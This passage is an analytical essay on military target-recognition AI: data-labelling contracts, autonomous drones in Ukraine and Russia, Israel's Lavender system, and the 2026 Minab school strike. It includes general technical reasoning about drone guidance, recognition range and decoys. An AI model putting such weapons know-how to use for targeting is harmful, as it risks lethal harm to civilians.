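| Synthetic data from Applied Intuition | US Air Force, September 2023 and August 2024 | None | None |
| First Linchpin contracts | US Army, September 2023 | $2 million | None |
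| Maven labelling bridge | NGA, July 2024 | $24 million | None |
| Sequoia labelling | NGA, September 2025 | Up to $708.3 million | None |
| Software Defined Swarms | Dstl, February 2026 | None | None |
| Data collection kit | US Navy, delivered March 2026 | None | None |
| ANVIL | Dstl and British Army, in use by 2026 | None | New targets within 24 hours |

The sums can't show that buyers value labels more than simulation, because most of the simulation contracts have no published price. Labelling also takes many hours of skilled work, while a simulator can produce thousands of images once somebody has built the scenes, so an army could regard simulation as essential and still spend much less on it.

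There is less evidence for countries other than the United States and Britain. NATO completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025, as European Security & Defence notes, but this was a finished system for its headquarters, so the purchase doesn't show what NATO spends on data. France has supported the MOCEM radar simulator for more than two decades. In China, the ATRNet-STAR radar dataset shows that a military university was willing to pay for real measurements. But the university recorded civilian vehicles and published the images for researchers, so the project is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces buy for their weapons. There is too little evidence to say whether Israel's forces mainly buy data, make their own or rely on the companies that build their weapons.

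### Shortage or market?

The simplest explanation for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million is that NGA doesn't have enough labels. The agency says Maven's algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling", and it raised its budget after seven years of Maven, when it already had a large collection. It would have had little reason to raise the budget if pretrained models or simulation had made labels unnecessary.

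But a large contract also requires a supplier able to fulfil it. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reports that Enabled Intelligence, founded in 2020, beat the larger Scale AI for the Sequoia contract. When suppliers compete, a rich buyer can usually get more by paying more. Rising spending would then mean that labels had become easier to buy, much as armies spend heavily on fuel without lacking it.

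Labels may also need replacing. Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told European Security & Defence that an adversary would probably change how its equipment looks to a sensor, which would quickly make a recognition dataset obsolete. Boyd added that American military networks can't yet send updated models to devices in the field without delay. An army facing such an adversary has to keep buying labels even if it had enough last year, and some of the models trained on them may reach the field too late to help.

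Buyers already hold figures that could help distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would be the cost of adding one new vehicle type to a recogniser at a fixed recall and false-alarm rate, measured on real images. If that cost has fallen since 2017, buyers can now purchase the data they need. If it has stayed high or risen while spending grew, the shortage persists. A breakdown of the orders under Sequoia would also help, by showing whether they were for types that NGA has never covered, which would suggest a gap, or for new labels of the same tanks, which would suggest upkeep. A funded programme that had stopped because no images of its target existed would be stronger evidence of a shortage.

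Special Operations Command's experience is the best guide for now. Although it belongs to the world's best-funded military, it has plenty of data on some objects and almost none on others. A military can pay people to label images of a ship only if somebody has already filmed it. For a ship that nobody has filmed, the command is trying to buy a simulation, and the Air Force's contracts suggest that buyers don't yet know how far they can rely on simulated data.

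## Was missing data what held autonomous weapons back?

We can't tell from contracts whether a shortage of images delayed anything, because a buyer can be short of images and still field a weapon. The war in Ukraine is a better test, because both sides have fielded drones that need labelled images of targets and drones that don't. Drone use there doesn't closely match either of the patterns we would expect if missing labels were the main obstacle. Drones that only follow a target chosen by an operator should have spread quickly, and drones that recognise their own targets should have come later, once somebody had labelled enough footage.

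### Drones that follow what the operator picked

The Molniya is a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state later paid for mass production. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study, describes its guidance as a target lock. Once the operator has picked a target, the software follows it by its contrast and motion, without classifying it, and keeps following it even if jamming cuts the radio link.

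Every mass-produced version of the Molniya has this lock, which needs no labelled images of targets. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 and about 400 of the better-known Lancets. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while the first Molniyas cost about $300. Bondar's account of the guidance relies partly on Russian media, but those outlets had little reason to understate what the drone can do.

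The Lancet, a loitering munition made by the Russian company ZALA Aero, is harder to judge. Russian reports describe neural networks that were retrained on larger datasets and can aim for weak points on particular vehicles. If so, the software needs labelled images of those vehicles, and Bondar infers that ZALA has many, including images of Western equipment. One Lancet operator described an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar connects the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for inspecting energy installations and spotting fires and floods. Companies with both civilian and military customers can draw on far more varied data than purely military ones, and Bondar considers this one reason for their success.

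But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS they doubt that the Lancet's final approach was automatic in one well-known strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, because the flight path in the video looked like manual control. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organisation, reports that footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering away and hitting a pile of debris. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds the target, and people on the ground choose it and send its position and picture to the Lancet, so a person has already recognised the target even if the last seconds of the flight are automatic.

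### A recogniser trained on public pictures

The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a kit, about the size of a bar of soap, that adds target recognition to existing attack drones. The company trained its model on openly available data. According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, the model can identify infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, armoured vehicles, tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. These figures come from the company and don't include recall or a false-alarm rate.

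Even so, ZIR is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that nobody could build such a recogniser without a large military archive. Public pictures are more useful for ZIR because its classes are broad. A model can learn to find "a tank" from photographs of any tank, but to distinguish a T-72 from a T-62 it needs enough examples of each. The company was still developing a drone that could search an area and attack without contact with an operator when CSIS interviewed it.

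ZIR fits a wider pattern. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers often start from open-source software and existing vision models, because building everything from scratch costs too much for a drone that flies only once. Russian developers do the same. Their V2U, a drone that may choose its own targets, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a detector that anyone can download. The standard version is pretrained on everyday photographs to recognise 80 categories of object, including people, cars and trucks but not tanks.

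Russia also adapts open-weight language models, including the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military software. These models may help a headquarters process documents, but they are much too large to run on a small drone, and their use is weak evidence of how well a drone's software recognises vehicles.

### How autonomous is the V2U?

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon in the V2U, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The best physical evidence comes from V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in 2025. Those from June and July contained modems for mobile networks, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so no operator could have chosen a target for them after launch. They carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the American company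 Nvidia that can run a detector on live video.

Stepanenko describes an unnamed Russian drone that closely resembles the V2U, citing May 2025 reports from a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. The drones reportedly navigated by the terrain below them, then detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval for the strike.

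A drone without a modem could fly to a stored location and dive, so a missing modem doesn't prove that the software chooses targets. The case for autonomous selection therefore depends on the drones' software and behaviour. In one incident in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven. Later wrecks had no modems, which rules out that explanation for those flights, but Bondar describes no similar incident involving them. Overall, the evidence makes autonomous target selection likely but not certain.

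It is also unclear how much the V2U depends on labels. Bondar reports that it runs YOLOv5, but also that it recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 is trained on labelled boxes and gives every detection a category. If the V2U runs it, somebody labelled the training images, even if the categories are as general as "vehicle". If the drone only looks for things that stand out and move, it needs no labels, but it will attack almost anything that does. An attack on a group of cars and civilians is consistent with either description.

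The V2U is therefore poor evidence that Russia had solved its data problem by 2025. Russia may have accepted a weapon that recognises targets badly.

Claims about other Russian weapons have even less support. Tom's Hardware reports that the MS001, a version of the Shahed drone, can find targets without coordinates (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). The claim comes from one Ukrainian general, and the powerful computer found in the wreckage could equally have been for navigation.

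### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

More detailed evidence comes from a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none transmitting radio signals. Wrecks from these attacks had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator.

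Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Experts could therefore see the terrain images it used for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to pick the final target itself, such as a propane tank. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

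If this account is right, the labelled images that the recogniser needed were not scarce. Propane tanks stand still, come in a few simple shapes and appear in many civilian photographs. The operator also chose the petrol station, which left far fewer objects that the software could mistake for a target. The drone reportedly failed at navigation, which more labelled images of propane tanks would not have prevented.

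All the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage. New York Times reporters saw two wrecks with Nvidia computers inside, but the article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the casualties Bondar had already linked to the V2U, unless those people were injured rather than killed, or the earlier cases were less well documented.

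Ukraine may have used such a weapon earlier. In *Ukraine*, a 2026 article for the Swiss news site Watson, Toggweiler reported that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck with autonomous drones in a test two years before. The test took place long before Avengers Labs opened, though the Ukrainian military already had its own labelled footage.

### Interceptors that attack Shaheds

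An operator still chooses the target for the Ukrainian drones that, according to headlines in June 2026, had begun shooting down Shaheds on their own. RBC-Ukraine reports that the operator watches the targets move in real time, picks one and gives the order to attack. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and steers into it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the technology automates 95 percent of the process. Under the American directive, the interceptor would still be semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target.

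The manufacturer went from a prototype to successful combat use near Kharkiv in less than a year, with support from Brave1. In his announcement, Fedorov didn't credit Brave1's image collection in particular, but the short development time suggests that training data were not a lasting obstacle.

Speed has since become a bigger problem, because even a detector that recognises every drone is little use on an interceptor too slow to catch them. Russia now also launches jet-powered Shaheds, and Ukrainian manufacturers are designing interceptors for ones that reach 600 kilometres an hour. Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile air-defence teams from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). In October 2026, a third of the jet-powered drones evaded interception (Katola, 2026,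 *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*).

| System | What the software decides | Needs labelled targets? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced Molniya | How to reach the object the operator picked | No | Fairly good |
| Lancet | Possibly the final approach | Only if it aims at parts of a vehicle | Disputed |
| ZIR kit | Which objects look like targets | Yes, from public sources | Company's account |
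| V2U | Probably which target to attack | Yes, if it runs YOLOv5 | Good on the missing radio, weaker on target choice |
| Molniya used in Zaporizhzhia | Probably the object to hit at a chosen site | Yes, but of a common civilian object | Detailed, but from one side |
| Ukrainian interceptor | How to reach and recognise the chosen Shahed | Probably | Defence minister's account |

### What the 70–80 percent figure measures

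CSIS reports that hits rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent with autonomous navigation. With or without it, the operator recognises the target, and the software takes over only once the operator has confirmed it. The rise therefore doesn't measure how well AI recognises targets.

CSIS attributes piloted drones' misses to jamming, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, the difficulty of chasing a moving vehicle, and pilot error, made worse by video that can arrive two or three seconds late. A drone that steers itself through the last stretch of its flight can avoid many of these problems, even if its software can't tell a tank from a truck.

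The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that cheap drone missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled pilots achieve, not the three to four times that CSIS gives as the general result. A "hit" means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, not necessarily on the weakest part of a tank.

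The figure can still help to show what recognition would add or take away. For a drone that chooses its own target,

chance of hitting a real target = chance of choosing a real target × chance of reaching the chosen object

Suppose the drone hits whatever its software selects 75 percent of the time, and the software selects a real target 60 percent of the time. The drone will hit a real target on 45 percent of flights (0.60 × 0.75), hit something else on 30 percent and miss on the other 25 percent. To match a piloted drone that succeeds 20 percent of the time, the software has to select a real target only about 27 percent of the time (0.27 × 0.75 is roughly 0.20).

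An army that counts only hits could therefore gain from a poor recogniser where jamming is heavy. But the autonomous drone would hit the wrong object on nearly a third of its flights, whereas a piloted drone that loses its link usually hits nothing important. All of these numbers except the 75 percent are invented. Measuring them would require flights of the same drone with the same guidance, some with an operator choosing the targets and others with a classifier, and nobody has published such a comparison.

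### Why was autonomy slow to spread?

In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds the country built that year. The simplest such feature, a target lock, needs no labelled data. If even that spread slowly, something other than a shortage of labels must have slowed it.

Stepanenko gives the sceptical view of the technology as it stood in June 2025, when neither side had used AI drones on a large scale. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer called machine vision on front-line drones "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and small quadcopters often couldn't get close enough to use the software. The head of another company blamed weak guidance algorithms. Stepanenko adds that Ukraine's efforts were fragmented and short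 of investment, computing power and AI specialists, but doesn't list a lack of labelled images among Ukraine's problems.

Cameras were another obstacle. The manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko said that the cameras on small piloted drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. At that distance, a picture 720 pixels wide with a 120-degree field of view spans 2 × 500 × tan 60°, or about 1,730 metres, so a tank seven metres long covers about three pixels. A model can't learn to recognise a tank from three pixels, however many labelled images it is trained on. A lens with a 30-degree view would give the same tank about 19 pixels, but the picture would cover much less ground.

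CSIS reports that the range of recognition in combat had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. Both accounts may be right, because some of the systems CSIS studied had much better cameras.

Jamming was the main reason to want autonomy, but from 2024 both armies turned to a simpler solution, drones controlled through a thin trailing fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot block. The operator can see the target until impact, so the drone needs no recognition software. Stepanenko says Russia developed these drones partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The cable adds weight and leaves less capacity for explosives, which may have sustained interest in autonomous guidance.

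Computers small and cheap enough for a disposable drone made that guidance possible. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its target-lock module costs $50 to $100, including the camera. The Nvidia computers found in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars, which could double the price of an early Molniya. Western sanctions didn't keep such parts out of Russia. Investigators identified 705 components for AI in Russian drones and other unmanned systems, and more than half came from companies based in the United States.

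A shortage of data also does not easily explain what happened to the Russian company Kronshtadt. It helped develop the retraining system Mushtra-E with a state institute that maintains a database for training vision models. It also promised swarms of cooperating drones, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had used them. By August 2025, observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Meanwhile, the Molniya, which came from garage workshops and had no target recognition, went into mass production. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) points to the same contrast at the national level, since Russia has struggled in the wider AI race.

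### What changed after June 2025

Parts of Stepanenko's assessment still held in August 2026. Meduza reported that both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target after an operator had chosen it. But Russia had by then removed the modems from its V2Us, and Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

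Stepanenko expected a lack of data to hold Russia back, because Russia would first need a large shared system for storing and analysing footage from the front, like Ukraine's DELTA, to train drones to distinguish between targets and avoid friendly forces. Russia announced its data service for developers in October 2026, more than a year after the first V2U reports and three months after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Until then, Russian companies had footage from their own drones. Russia therefore did not need a national service of this kind to field such drones, but it may still need one to make them accurate, which was the ability Stepanenko was writing about.

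Ukraine had the better-organised collection of labelled footage, but the first drone that CSIS judged likely to be fully autonomous in regular use was Russian. This also suggests that missing data was not what held autonomous weapons back.

Policy may explain part of the difference. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as possible but left the decision to attack to people, and that operators could override the software. Ukrainian soldiers still gave the same account in October 2026 in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), a report on drones that find, follow and destroy a target.

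However, the policy has never been a complete ban. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Fedorov announced as early as May 2025 that Ukraine had tested a "mothership" drone that could find targets and strike them with two smaller drones. The tests in Crimea go further toward autonomy. Policy and data are also not entirely separate explanations, because a rule that keeps a person in the decision can reflect doubts about the software, and an army that trusted its recogniser more might relax the rule.

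### Which targets were short of data?

How much data a recogniser needs depends heavily on the target. In the earlier count of combinations, a single type of ground vehicle accounted for 12,960 cases. For a Shahed in the air, cover and season hardly matter, which leaves 36 directions, five heights, three times of day and two sensors:

36 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,080

A person can also stand, crouch or lie down, wear many kinds of clothing and carry different equipment. With just ten postures and 20 combinations of clothing and equipment, the 12,960 cases become about 2.6 million. A dataset needs to cover only a fraction of these cases, but the differences between targets are still large enough to matter.

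A shortage of data delayed autonomous targeting of drones in flight only briefly, if at all. Ukraine's Zvook network, which listens for drones and missiles with microphones, needs only about a week to collect enough recordings to recognise a new type. Its data is sound rather than video, but the sound of an engine heard from the ground, like video of a drone in flight, contains little background clutter. Interceptors are limited more by their speed and the time available to launch them than by a lack of data.

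Labelled data mattered even less for buildings and other fixed sites. A missile can compare the ground below it with a stored picture of the route or the target, without classifying anything. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated this way in the 1980s, according to a study of Russian long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), a Ukrainian research group and a news site.

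At the start of the war, missing data was a barrier to recognising vehicles in the open. In 2022 the Avengers team found no product that could recognise Russian equipment in drone video, so it had to build a labelled dataset before it could train its own models. For broad classes such as "tank" and "truck", that barrier had largely gone by the end of 2024, when ZIR could offer a recogniser trained on public data. The harder task of telling similar types apart, and friend from enemy, remained.

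Missing data was most clearly the main limit on accuracy when vehicles were hidden under nets or trees. Public photographs seldom show such vehicles as they appear from a drone, and models need regular retraining as crews change their camouflage. Even for these vehicles, better labels help only if the camera captures the visible part in enough pixels.

People are the most difficult target, but only partly because of missing data. Civilian datasets contain huge numbers of labelled pedestrians, so developers never lacked examples for detecting a person in the open. Detecting someone who is lying in a trench or half hidden by leaves requires images that mostly come from combat. Deciding whether that person is a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender is a different problem, because annotators often can't tell from the image and so can't label it reliably.

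## Where does recognition still fail when data are plentiful?

More labelled data help a recogniser estimate the chance that an object belongs to a type, given what the sensor picks up, but even an almost exact estimate can leave the object's type uncertain. Suppose 30 percent of the objects that look like a certain howitzer from 500 metres are dummies, and the camera can't distinguish them from real guns at that distance. Even a perfect recogniser can only give each object a 70 percent chance of being real, however many more pictures from the same camera it is trained on. If a weapon attacks all of these objects, about three in ten of its targets will be dummies.

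Reducing that error takes a different sensor, a closer look or information from elsewhere. The 70 percent figure also holds only until the enemy puts out more dummies.

### When the enemy changes

Ukrainian and Russian forces use inflatable tanks and fake artillery that confuse both software and human operators, according to CSIS. In the same study, CSIS says AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it gives no figures and also lists decoys among the most pressing problems in target recognition.

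Decoys are hard to label, too. An annotator who works only from the picture will mark a good dummy as a howitzer, and a model trained on that label will make the same mistake. Labelling the dummy correctly requires other evidence. A second sensor sometimes helps. The thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone used in Ukraine, can indicate whether a vehicle was running recently or has been abandoned.

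Labelled images can help more with camouflage, because the real vehicle is still partly visible. Stein and colleagues recovered part of the accuracy lost to camouflage by adding suitable training pictures. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* includes methods of concealing vehicles in its list of things a model needs real examples of.

A dataset can become outdated even if the vehicles in it stay the same. The Avengers team's road-camera footage, and the models trained on it, became less useful after the Russian retreat from northern Ukraine, when equipment stopped moving freely along the roads in most areas.

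Test data become outdated in the same way. The team's validation set for a Russian tank includes pictures of it in other paint colours, camouflaged, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. This lets the team measure whether a model still recognises the tank after changes the team already knows about. If the tank's appearance changes in a way the set doesn't include, the model's score will stay the same while its accuracy at the front falls.

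### How fast can a model catch up?

Ukraine's Zvook network detects aircraft and missiles using microphones and curved mirrors that concentrate sound. Its software first separates possible threats from cars, birds and voices, then identifies the type of aircraft or missile. A detection usually appears in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, within 12 seconds. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent but doesn't say whether that is a share of the alerts or of the harmless sounds.

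The team needs about a week to collect recordings of a new type of drone or missile, and then updates the software on all the stations remotely. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles* reports that most of the sounds came from the internet, that others were recordings of aircraft and rockets made with the military's help, and that engineers keep adding more.

The network is also cheap to extend. CSIS estimated that each station costs about $500 and that the network covered about 20,000 square kilometres. By 2026 the company's sensors covered Ukraine's airspace up to 1,000 metres for less than €50 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Zvook covers Ukraine's skies for under €50 million*.

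Zvook supports an optimistic reply to the problem of ageing data: an army that retrains quickly enough can keep up. In a simple model, the enemy changes something every T days and an update takes d days. The recogniser is then out of date for this share of the time:

d ÷ T

If updating the model takes one week, a change every ten weeks leaves it out of date 10 percent of the time, and a change every two weeks leaves it out of date half the time. If an update takes one day, as Dstl says of its ANVIL system, a change every two weeks leaves the model out of date only 7 percent of the time.

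But the delay begins when the enemy makes the change, and the developer may not notice it for some time. Air defenders soon learn about a missile that Zvook fails to recognise, because it explodes. If a detector misses a tank under a new kind of net, the data may contain no trace of the tank, so nobody knows that the model needs retraining. The average delay also hides the worst case, because an army can save a change for the first day of an offensive, when a week's delay does the most harm.

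Fast retraining also leaves little time for testing, and a model that improves on new targets may get worse on old ones. Stein and colleagues saw this when they tuned their pictures to one rare type of camouflage. Some changes need more than new data. For example, Zvook has developed a separate sensor for small piloted drones, described in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. A January paper from NATO (2026) lists protection against deception among the things Ukraine's acoustic systems still need.

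Speed therefore works well against targets that reveal themselves, such as missiles and attack drones. It works less well against hidden vehicles, and it doesn't help when the sensor can't distinguish a decoy from the real target.

### Labels that a picture doesn't contain

When the potential target is a person, a recognition system often lacks the information needed to tell whether an attack would be legal. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, that depends on the person's role and conduct, both of which can change within seconds. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but they accept the basic distinction between fighters and civilians.

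| Status | What it depends on | What a camera can show |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces | Belonging to them, with exceptions such as medics | Often a uniform or weapon |
| Civilian | Not belonging to an armed force | No positive sign |
| Civilian taking a direct part in fighting | What the person is doing at that time | Sometimes the act, seldom its purpose |
| Wounded and out of the fight | Being unable to fight and not trying to | A body that isn't moving |
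| Surrendering | Clearly expressing the intention to surrender | Sometimes raised hands or a white cloth |

A label stays the same when the situation changes. If an annotator marks a man as "infantry" and he then drops his rifle and raises his hands, the label was correct when it was made but doesn't show whether anyone may still attack him. Developers could train a model on video of people surrendering, since the gesture is visible, but they would need many examples, and archives built around successful strikes probably contain few. The need is practical. The CSIS study opens with a Russian soldier who said he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered.

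Wounded soldiers are harder to label. A man lying still may be unconscious, hiding or aiming, and two careful annotators can disagree. If a developer keeps only the frames on which they agree, the training set loses difficult cases that still occur on the battlefield. The protocol says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. A recogniser can't follow that rule just by choosing the class with the highest score, because "soldier" may score highest at only 55 percent. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and that can't be learned from the images. Russian V2U drones, which probably choose their own targets, have reportedly already hit civilians.

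### What Lavender learned from

The best-documented attempt to sort people by machine learning used surveillance records instead of camera images. Israel's army used the system, called Lavender, in Gaza, and the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

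Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the names it produced. But one source described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The developers trained the system on records of known militants, and it searched for people with similar records. Signs included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. A week after Abraham's report, the Guardian described a 2023 lecture in which the colonel who headed AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, explained a similar method. The colonel started with the known members of a group and used data science to find the rest.

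In positive-unlabelled learning, the training data contain confirmed examples of one class and a large unlabelled remainder, which mixes undiscovered members of that class with everybody else. Nobody has confirmed that anyone in the remainder is a civilian, so the result depends heavily on whether the confirmed examples are labelled correctly.

Some of the people labelled as militants in Lavender's training data apparently were not militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included staff of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defence workers, who carry out rescues. A model trained this way will tend to give other rescuers high scores, since their phones and contacts look like those of people labelled as militants. Adding more records labelled the same way would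 make the model repeat this mistake more consistently. Officers said Lavender also marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

The reported error rate comes from a check the army made about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its wide use. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. The true figure could be higher, because the check measured links to Hamas, and not everyone with such a link is a fighter. If the reviewers defined "operative" as loosely as the training team did, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result.

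The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. These statements are hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture, although the lecture was about the fighting in 2021 and the colonel stressed that people made the decisions.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified army intelligence database. As of May 2025 it named more than 47,000 people as members of the two groups' military wings and listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The army disputed the figures. Lavender's error rate can't be calculated from them, because many people died near a target or in strikes unrelated to Lavender, and the army may have killed fighters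 it couldn't name. Testing the 90 percent figure would require the training data, the definition of "operative" and the sampled names, none of which outsiders have been able to examine.

Abraham's sources also described strikes on homes hours after software had signalled that a marked man was there, sometimes without a new check that he was still inside. Even if the man had been correctly identified, the strike could kill only his family, because his recorded location was out of date.

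### The school in Minab

An outdated record about a building appears to have caused one of the deadliest mistakes of the 2026 war on Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security identifies the missiles as Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

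American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the software that began by labelling objects in drone video. According to O'Connor, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven now works with Anthropic's language model Claude. Commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

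The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the painted walls were visible from 2018.

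The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, says an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

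Planners also had more general warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

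If these reports are right, more training images would have made little difference, because a person had recognised the change seven years earlier and software had flagged the records as old. The failure was in connecting the two and acting on them. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years, including by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was military before approving a strike.

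How far AI contributed to the Minab strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely. Later reports gave software a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon investigation had found AI-assisted targeting contributed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

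These accounts can be reconciled. Even when it works as designed, software that ranks targets from a database will recommend a school if the database lists it as a naval building. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, which is also compatible with the other accounts. It is still unclear whether the people approving the strike checked less because the list came from Maven. Press reports cite over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings as causes, but settling the question would require the interviews with those involved, which U.S. Central Command has restricted to a handful of officers.

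The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing the findings of its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. By 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, it had published no findings.

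Speed is a poor excuse for skipping the checks. If re-examining a target takes an hour, 125 people could re-examine 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The hour is an assumption, but the American military employs thousands of intelligence staff, and sites like the base in Minab were on its lists long before the war. It may still have lacked the right staff. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 it was already hard to find people for the work.

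### Would a machine do better than a tired soldier?

Some of the same evidence supports more automation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that people missed changes in satellite images that AI would probably have caught, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. The military already has software that compares old and new images, but reviewers normally request a comparison only after noticing something odd. Running the software on every target before a strike would be an easy improvement.

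People also make terrible mistakes without AI. O'Connor cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose overwhelmed crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. CSIS found that Ukrainian analysts miss more in drone footage as they tire and lose concentration. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and a drone can take a closer look without risking a pilot's life.

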